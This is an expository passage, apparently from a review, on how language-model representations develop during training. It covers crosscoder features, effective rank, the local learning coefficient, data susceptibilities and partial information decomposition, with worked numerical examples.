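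More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. A language model's complexity ratings for 100 features had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier studies found that Pythia's induction heads formed by about step 5,000, so these features are a poor guide to when the heads form. A head could start copying long before the middle layer has a feature that meets the study's rule for induction. Under that rule, the feature must respond to the second occurrence of a pair of tokens but not the first.

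To connect features with behaviour, Ge and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features for the phrase that separates the noun from its verb. Ablating a few tens of features disrupted agreement at every stage of training, and three different features were the most important at different times. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that the agreement circuit changes during training. Keeping only the top features restored performance on agreement but not on the harder task with two people, which probably needs other features.

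### From tokens to grammatical classes

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared only two or three checkpoints at a time but examined the features in more detail. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about 1 billion weights, and chose checkpoints around changes in agreement accuracy or in the middle layer's activity. For Pythia, they mainly compared the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

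They estimated each feature's indirect effect ($\mathrm{IE}$), which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature's strength were zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 would have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Some of the features they found in Pythia were:

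| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied more on features for particular tokens early in training and more on features for whole grammatical classes later. New features kept gaining importance after 4 billion training tokens, although agreement accuracy had already levelled off above 90%.

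In BLOOM, many early features responded to only one language, while later ones responded to the same grammatical role in several. By the last checkpoint, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important agreement features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

Bayazit and colleagues also ablated important features one at a time and compared the damage at pairs of checkpoints. On one agreement task, the ratio of the damage at Pythia's 1-billion-token checkpoint to the damage at its 128-million-token checkpoint had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE but only 0.32 with relative decoder norm. The gap between the two correlations was usually smaller on other comparisons, and the norm occasionally had the higher correlation. Still, someone who wants to know when a feature starts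 to matter for a task should measure its effect on that task.

RelIE does not reflect the size or sign of the effects. A feature that helps by 0.2 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.2 at another gets a share of 0.5 at each. The finding that features shift towards grammar also depends on people's descriptions of the text that activates each feature, and the early features were the hardest to describe. The weak link with complexity in Ge and colleagues' results is consistent with this shift but does not suggest that it is universal.

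### When the output weights lag behind

A model could represent the right answer internally before it can express it. The last step in a language model is the readout, a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If $h$ is the final activity and $w_v$ is the row for token $v$, the token's score before softmax is $h\cdot w_v$. If these have become $h'$ and $w'_v$ by a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

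$$h'\cdot w'_v - h\cdot w_v = (h'-h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

A capability can therefore appear in the output because the activity changed, because the readout changed, or both.

He and colleagues tracked the readout by training a crosscoder directly on its weights, using every token's row at 32 checkpoints. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, the change peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from a chance alignment of the measures used ($p=0.12$).

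At step 512, a linear classifier could tell from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's final-layer activations whether a subject was singular or plural, with nearly perfect accuracy, but the model itself still chose between the two verb forms at chance. Dating emergence by outputs would miss this earlier stage. A slow readout alone does not explain the gap, because readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same activations. None of them used the direction that separated singular from plural.

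The evidence of a lag is clearer for ordinary next-token prediction. In the 1-billion-weight model, replacing the step-256 readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 while the activity stayed the same.

To test whether the readout's learning speed affects this timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million weights and changed only the readout's learning rate. The median readout feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate. When the readout learned faster, the output also caught up sooner with what a classifier could find in the activity. Final losses differed by at most 0.06. This is good causal evidence for these small models, although each setting had only one run. The effect could be weaker in larger models, where the readout makes up a smaller share of the weights.

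### How much depends on the dictionary

A crosscoder is itself a trained model, and its errors can look like changes in the network. Dead features are a common problem. They never become active on the test text, so they waste part of the dictionary. A very rare feature can also look dead if the test text is too short. Bayazit et al. had an average of 19 dead features out of 16,384 in their main Pythia comparison, but 425 when they compared OLMo checkpoints at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. He et al. had none. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare distilled models, adds a term to the training loss to counter dead features.

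Researchers can measure what a crosscoder misses by replacing the model's real activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the main Pythia comparison, this raised the loss by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 at the three checkpoints. An increase of 0.54 lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by 42%. The early model's loss had less room to rise because its predictions were already poor, but the crosscoder clearly misses useful information in the final model. Failing to find a feature in the final model with the crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

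Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but they can split one feature into several that exist at different times. Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long stretches of repeated text, each present for a separate part of training. Counting them individually would suggest that the model repeatedly lost and relearned the same concept. More likely, the feature's response to text changed slightly, and a single shared code cannot represent that change. Researchers should group features with similar directions before counting how many appear and disappear.

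The count also depends on a cut-off. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that ordinary crosscoder training does not force any feature to belong to only one model, so researchers decide which features do by comparing norms afterwards. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present only if its norm was above 0.3, because even absent features keep a small positive norm in their version of the crosscoder.

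The choice of checkpoints can matter even more. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for the 1-billion-weight model, 24% of readout features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%. By contrast, in 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries, the readout's main reorganisation fell in the same window. The timing of a broad change is therefore more trustworthy than the number of features that appear or disappear.

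### Effective rank

Effective rank summarises a representation without a dictionary. A researcher records a layer's activity on many texts and subtracts the average, which gives $M$ vectors of $d$ numbers each. If these are the rows of a matrix $F$, their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}F^\top F$$

Its eigenvalues $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_d$ are the amounts of variance along $d$ perpendicular directions. Let $p_i$ be each direction's share of the total. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

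$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}, \qquad r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

It ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to $d$, when every direction has the same variance. With four directions:

| Eigenvalues | Largest share | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25% | 4.00 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 97% | 1.18 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40% | 3.60 |
| 28, 4, 3, 2 | 76% | 2.25 |

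Between the last two rows, every eigenvalue grows, but the effective rank falls. A falling effective rank therefore means that variance has become more concentrated, which can happen without the model discarding anything. Effective rank also doesn't measure what the directions represent, so a model could replace all its features while its effective rank stayed the same.

A few unusual tokens can also distort effective rank. When Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) tracked it during fine-tuning in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, they left out the first position of every sequence because that position often acts as an attention sink.

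### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank in OLMo 2 and Pythia models. They used the last layer's activity at the final token of each text. While the training loss fell fairly steadily, the effective rank went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** The rank fell quickly while the learning rate was still increasing to its full value, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text.
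- **Expansion.** The rank then grew by a factor of two to three.
- **Compression.** Variance became concentrated in fewer directions again.

The pattern also appeared in other layers and in models with fewer than 1 billion weights. OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights went through more than one cycle, with further expansion and compression late in training.

The collapse, the turning point in Pythia's features and the reorganisation of its readout all fall in the same early part of training, when Pythia's learning rate also stops rising (at step 1,430). The three findings may have a common cause, so they are not independent signs of a new stage of learning. In He and colleagues' small models, halving the length of the learning-rate increase did not move the readout's feature peak, but their checkpoints may have been too far apart to show a small shift.

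Li and colleagues linked the later phases to different abilities. During expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short phrases in its training text, in line with the n-gram phases, and this match peaked near the end of expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on the multiple-choice science test SciQ improved in both phases. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and many other things change as training continues.

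They also tested the finished models after removing some directions from their activity. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, the 1-billion-weight Pythia model's accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%, about what guessing among four answers would give. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. So although variance becomes more concentrated during compression, the information needed for this test is not concentrated in the highest-variance directions.

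A simplified model may explain the phases. It has linear features, fewer feature dimensions than possible outputs, and some outputs that are much more common than others. Training first separates the common outputs, then expands the representation, and finally fits in the rare outputs by reusing directions that are already strong. Compression disappeared when Li and colleagues made all outputs equally common, removed the shortage of dimensions, or replaced the usual loss with squared error. These are causal results for the simplified model, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism drives compression in a full transformer.

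Cheng and colleagues also saw effective rank rise and then fall in their models. The model they first trained on formal logic later had a much lower effective rank than the one they first trained on strings from artificial languages. The two predicted ordinary text equally well, so effective rank is not a simple measure of how well a model predicts text. The logic-trained model averaged 87% on the 17 skill tasks, compared with 80% for the other model. The lower rank may not be the reason, because each model was trained only once and their preliminary training differed.

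### Geometry after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues measured effective rank in Tülu 3.1, which starts from an 8-billion-weight Llama model and goes through three such stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Rises |
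| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Automatic checks of its own answers, such as whether a sum is right | Falls |

Li and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from different pretraining checkpoints. Later checkpoints had higher effective ranks. After fine-tuning, they fitted the training conversations better but did no better on a different set of instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that this expansion in rank helps a model memorise its examples but makes it worse at handling new kinds of request. But later checkpoints have also had more pretraining, which could affect fine-tuning in other ways.

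In the reinforcement learning experiment, after 2,400 steps the model was more likely than before to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256 attempts. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on some problems and stops finding rare solutions to others. Suppose that before training a model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%, and that afterwards it solves them on 90% and 0%. The average success rate per attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the earlier model almost always solves both problems, but the later one can solve only the first.

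The effective rank fell over the same steps, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a higher rank helps a model search more widely. But rewarding correct answers could both make outputs less varied and lower the rank, without either change causing the other. The evidence also comes from one sequence of training stages, with reinforcement learning last, so it cannot show whether the rank would fall the same way from a different starting point.

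## Measuring the complexity of a solution during training

Features and effective rank describe a network's activity. Researchers can also measure its complexity by how tightly the training data constrain the weights. This measure doesn't require a list of skills or features.

The number of weights can overstate a solution's complexity, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In the two-layer linear network, a mode's output depends only on the product $a = pq$. The settings $p=2, q=3$ and $p=1, q=6$ behave identically, so the data can determine only one quantity, the product, even though there are two weights. Similarly, in a network with ReLU neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

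Statisticians call such models singular. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, describes how this freedom affects learning. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory's main quantity so that researchers could measure it for a single solution.

### Complexity as shrinking volume

Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks,

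$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The logarithmic factor matters much less, and it disappears when the whole number $m$ is 1. Three small examples show what $\lambda$ measures:

| Loss | Weights within the tolerance | $\lambda$ | Volume left if $\epsilon$ falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | A disc of area $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 1% |
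| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | A strip of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 10% |
| $w^4$ | An interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 32% |

The data determine both weights in the first example but only one in the second. In the third, the data determine the single weight, but the loss is so flat near zero that many values are almost as good as the best one.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, a model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. Directions in which the loss stays constant or barely changes lower $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million weights to recognise handwritten digits and estimated its $\lambda$ at about 1,000, far below $d/2$, which is about 930,000.

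The LLC also has an advantage over measures of flatness based on curvature, because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights, by contrast, can change the curvature without changing the function. The LLC does depend on the data, so the same weights can have a different LLC on novels than on computer code.

### Trading loss against complexity

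The LLC matters in Bayesian learning, where the learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of choosing one setting. After $n$ examples, each setting has a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}$ times its prior probability, where $L(w)$ is the average loss on those examples. To find the total for the region around $w^*$, note that weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The region therefore counts for roughly

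$$Z \approx e^{-nL(w^*)}\,V(1/n) \propto e^{-nL(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$$

Taking the negative logarithm, and leaving out smaller terms, gives the region's free energy:

$$F \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda\ln n$$

A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 5$, while solution B has a loss of 0.05 and $\lambda = 50$:

| Examples $n$ | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
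|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 395 |
| 7,200 | 764 | 804 |
| 8,100 | 855 | 855 |
| 9,000 | 946 | 905 |
| 20,000 | 2,050 | 1,495 |

With few examples, the simpler solution A is more probable despite its higher loss. The two solutions become equally probable when $0.05n = 45\ln n$, at about 8,100 examples, and beyond that the more complex solution is more probable. The switch is sharp because a difference of 40 in free energy makes the solution with lower free energy $e^{40}$ times as probable as the other.

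In 2023, Chen and colleagues found such a switch in a toy model of superposition, a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Its main solutions arrange the inputs' directions as regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. In theory, the switch from pentagon to hexagon occurs at 601 examples, and sampling from the posterior placed it at about 600. The theoretical figure includes constant terms that the formula above omits. Without them, it would be about 445, so the formula is only a rough guide for small datasets.

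### Sample size is not training time

The switch from A to B happens because $n$ grows, but a training run follows a path through the weights, often with a fixed dataset. It may slow down near a saddle or settle in a solution with little posterior probability. We can't tell from the free energies of A and B how long gradient descent would take to get from one to the other, or whether it ever would.

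Still, Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training. Their network paused at one polygon after another, and at each transition the loss fell while the estimated LLC rose. They proposed that transitions in training have counterparts in the Bayesian theory. The proposal fits their toy model, but it does not follow from the free-energy formula.

In grokking, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly. If their losses are equal, the solution with the lower LLC has the lower free energy at essentially every $n$, so the trade-off between loss and complexity does not explain the delay before generalisation. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore use the LLC only to assess which solution the theory favours, and attribute the timing of the change to the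 optimiser.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach point out that gradient descent on random batches is noisy, and that under some conditions it behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites theoretical and experimental support for this correspondence but calls it a hypothesis rather than a theorem. Researchers can also use the LLC more modestly, to measure how the shape of the loss around each checkpoint changes over training. This use does not depend on the hypothesis, because the shape of the loss around a checkpoint is the same however training got there.

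### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the checkpoint's weights at random, in a way that favours low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. They draw weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

The second term keeps the draws near the checkpoint $w^*$. If the volume scales as $\epsilon^\lambda$ and this term has little influence, the average rise in loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Rearranging gives the estimate:

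$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average } L(w) - L(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}$$

With 100,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 8,690. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.02 above the checkpoint's, the estimated LLC is 174.

To draw the samples, researchers usually run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from the checkpoint, each step uses a small batch to move the weights by

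$$\Delta w = \frac{\delta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\Big) + \text{noise of variance } \delta$$

The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss, the middle term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. After many steps, the researcher discards the early part of the chain and averages the loss over the rest. In their largest tests, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps and kept the last 10%.

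The researcher has to choose the step size $\delta$, the strength of the pull $\gamma$, the inverse temperature $\beta$, the batch size and the length of the chain. Several signs indicate a poor choice:

- The loss keeps growing until the chain "blows up". A smaller step size may prevent this.
- The estimate is negative. The sampler has then found weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which was probably not at a minimum.
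- The acceptance probability is low. This is how often a more exact sampler would have accepted the same steps, and a low value suggests that the draws are inaccurate.
- Repeated chains from the same checkpoint give very different estimates.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the true LLC. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. For other networks the true LLC is unknown, so they recommend comparing estimates made with the same settings. In an image classifier, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and improved test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero.

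Checkpoints from the middle of training pose another problem, because the theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, and these checkpoints rarely are. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their estimates for transformers may not be accurate. They expect the ordering of the estimates to be more reliable, so that a head with a higher estimate has a higher LLC.

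*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume, which counts weights as nearby if the network's output probabilities stay close to the original ones. The original network has the best possible score by definition, so the method doesn't require the network to be at a minimum of the loss. It also avoids the artificial pull towards the checkpoint and needs fewer samples.

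### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights and no MLPs. They divided the model's development into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then learned longer sequences, including ones with gaps. It then formed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads, and training settled in the final stage. According to Barez and colleagues, the LLC curve changed when these events occurred.

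The order of the stages agrees with the n-gram phases and with the two-part structure of the induction circuit. But a bend in the LLC curve shows only that the shape of the loss has changed, so researchers needed other measurements to find out what the model had learned in each stage.

Wang and colleagues made the measure more specific by sampling the weights of one attention head while holding all other weights fixed. In the same kind of transformer, the heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' roles at the end of training: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that predict common sequences. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more sequences, while those with a lower LLC carried out simple rules, such as copying or matching brackets.

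Wang and colleagues also varied the text on which they measured the loss. Two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a higher LLC on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the predictions that worsened most often involved punctuation and special characters, which supports their prediction. This is better evidence than matching a curve to a known event, because they used the LLC to predict a difference between the heads and then tested it by ablation.

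Wang and colleagues also measured the LLC using the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer. On this simpler text, the LLC of some first-layer heads began to fall in the third stage, when previous-token heads formed. The researchers took this as a sign that these heads were shifting from processing simple sequences to processing more complex ones together with the second layer, and other tests supported that interpretation.

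### Complexity during grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) while small networks learned addition modulo 53. The networks had two layers of weights and squared each hidden neuron's input. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen examples improved. The estimate used only training data, and accuracy on that data had barely changed.

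This differs from the toy model of superposition, where each transition lowered the loss and raised the LLC. Here the loss was already close to zero, so the network could only become simpler. The LLC also provided information that the average curvature did not. The two rose and fell together until the network generalised, but then the LLC kept falling while the average curvature began to rise.

The paper's measured curve supports this account better than its formulas, which don't show on their own that generalising lowers the LLC. For a network with $K$ hidden neurons and a modulus of $p$, the LLC of the memorising solution is at most $pK/2$, while that of a typical generalising solution is $K(3p-1)/2$. With 1,024 neurons and a modulus of 53, these come to about 27,000 and 81,000, so the generalising solution looks more complex. The comparison is unfair, because the memorising formula treats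 the first layer as frozen and counts only the freedom of the second layer. Cullen and colleagues also note that a generalising solution can have a lower LLC if it effectively uses fewer neurons.

### Billion-parameter models

By 2026, researchers had applied the LLC and related measures to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out that these studies had no independently identified circuit to check the estimates against. They therefore used ablation and other interventions to find a bracket-matching circuit in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, then compared it with the shape of the loss around all 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints.

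Ji and colleagues first found that the usual sampling method, under standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this left the loss with almost no influence on the samples. They instead accepted only samples that barely changed the predictions.

Even then, the estimate depended on the settings. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature $\mu$ adds

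$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho\mu}{1+\rho\mu}, \qquad \rho = \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}$$

to the estimated LLC. A direction with a curvature of 0.001 adds 0.05 when $\rho = 100$ but 0.45 when $\rho = 10{,}000$. If a network had only very steep and completely flat directions, a wide range of settings would give the same answer. In Pythia, the curvatures had no clear gap between steep and flat, so the estimate kept growing as $\rho$ increased. There may be no single number to report for such a model, which makes it important to use the same settings at every checkpoint and to repeat the analysis with others.

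Ji and colleagues found that changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of ablating it, with a median correlation of 0.51 after they controlled for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. However, the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared a component's curvature with the typical ablation curve for the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share.

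An estimate that counts constrained directions, as the LLC does, was more specific to individual components. Its correlation with a component's own ablation effect was 0.40, compared with 0.13 for the model-wide trend. But among the 26 components of the bracket circuit, the correlation with ablation was only 0.09. A component can become more important because the loss gets steeper in directions that are already constrained. This hardly changes the count, so the LLC may not detect the strengthening of an existing circuit.

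These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between components' LLC estimates and their ablation effects was 0.64 on the artificial brackets and 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Choosing data to change what forms

Because the LLC depends on the data, researchers can ask how a small change in the data would affect a particular part of the network. A susceptibility measures this response. Let $\phi$ be the rise in loss when only one component's weights vary, and let $h$ be the amount of extra weight on some kind of training example. The susceptibility is

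$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\langle\phi\rangle$$

where $\langle\phi\rangle$ is the average over sampled weights. Researchers can estimate it without retraining by checking whether the disturbances that raise $\phi$ also raise the loss on those examples. If they do so more than for the data overall, $\chi$ is negative, because giving the examples more weight would make such disturbances less likely.

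Wang and Murfet turn this calculation round, in a method they call patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each internal quantity and a column for each kind of example. Ignoring a constant factor, a small change in the data $dh$ changes the internal quantities by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired $d\mu$ is then

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

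where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the matrix's pseudoinverse. For example, if one internal quantity has susceptibilities of 2 and 1 to two kinds of text, the smallest way to raise it by 0.5 is to increase their weights by 0.2 and 0.1.

Researchers used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit in the two-layer transformer, then trained new models, giving those tokens more or less weight in training. Ignoring them almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them four times made the heads form sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. Induction heads depend strongly on repetition in the training text, so some effect from reweighting was to be expected, and the more useful result is that susceptibilities found the right tokens.

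A second experiment was harder. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, but the training data allowed a shortcut. A model could also get every example right by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but are not nested, appeared only in the test. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design two kinds of extra training string, on which both rules still gave the same answer. They trained 100 models on each dataset:

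| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% |
| With "almost nested" strings | Favour the shortcut | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | Favour true nesting | 50% |

Both changes worked, but the second did not work in the way intended. Its extra strings were meant to raise the LLC of the shortcut, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of true nesting fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a method based on very small changes. Once they had measured the new LLCs, the theory correctly predicted which solution would become more common, but the original calculation had predicted those LLCs incorrectly.

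Susceptibilities have also been informative outside language. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a network to simulate falling particles and found that one susceptibility changed sign when the network began to handle collisions. In another experiment, a transformer learned to generate grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the transformer would learn this best from sparsely filled grids, and models retrained with more of these grids learned it faster.

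### Predicting a stage before it happens

Barez and colleagues observe that the evidence for the LLC is still largely retrospective. After training, researchers find a transition in the LLC curve and match it to an event they already know about. With enough bends in the curve and enough known events, some will coincide by chance. Researchers can also adjust the sampling settings, which makes chance matches more likely.

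The experiments on brackets, induction heads and filled grids partly answer this objection, because the researchers used their measurements to choose an intervention and then trained new models to test it. The results show that these measurements can respond to something that matters for learning, but not that someone watching a run could forecast its next stage, which Barez and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated.

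Grokking is one setting where researchers could test whether the LLC forecasts generalisation. In the grokking curves, the LLC peaked before accuracy on unseen examples rose, although an observer could recognise the peak only after the curve had started to fall. For a fair test, researchers would use some seeds to choose the sampling settings and a rule for detecting a peak, then forecast generalisation in new runs before looking at their test accuracy.

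## Dividing information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

The LLC can show how complex each of two attention heads is, but not whether they carry the same information or whether later layers need both. To distinguish these cases, researchers choose a target, such as the next token, and work out how information about it is divided among sources, such as the two heads.

### What pairwise mutual information misses

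The earlier example of two tossed coins is a case of XOR. If the independent fair bits $X_1$ and $X_2$ stand for the coins, their XOR, $Y$, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither input alone gives any information about $Y$, so $I(X_1;Y)=I(X_2;Y)=0$, but together they determine it, so $I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1$ bit. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) points out that the inputs also carry no information about each other. Measuring only pairs of variables therefore cannot distinguish this system from three independent coin flips.

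Joint mutual information measures how much information the inputs together provide about the output, but not how that information is distributed among them. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both. If both contain the same unencrypted message, either is enough. The two letters together provide the same amount of information in both cases.

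### Three equations and four unknowns

In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to separate such cases. With two sources, it divides their information about the target into four parts:

$$I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

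Redundancy ($\mathrm{Red}$) is information that each source carries on its own. Unique information ($\mathrm{Un}_1$ or $\mathrm{Un}_2$) is information that only one source carries, and synergy ($\mathrm{Syn}$) is information available only from both together. For example, *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures, with the picture and the question as the sources and the model's answer as the target. The decomposition describes what the model's answer depends on, whether or not the answer is right.

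The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, but the three equations have four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to add a rule, usually a formula for redundancy, and find the other parts by subtraction.

One result does not depend on the rule. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Syn} - \mathrm{Red}$$

A rule that gives 0.2 bits more redundancy must therefore also give 0.2 bits more synergy and 0.2 bits less unique information for each source. If synergy minus redundancy is positive, synergy is at least as large as that difference under any rule that never gives negative redundancy.

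A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information (MMI) rule:

$$\mathrm{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

Redundancy cannot exceed the MMI value without making some unique information negative, so MMI gives an upper bound on redundancy, as Riedl and Rosas note. It therefore also gives the largest possible synergy, which makes emergence easier to claim.

### COPY, XOR and AND

In the COPY system, both sources and the target are always the same fair bit. In the AND system, the sources are independent fair bits and the target is 1 only if both are 1. The MMI rule gives these results, in bits:

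| System | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

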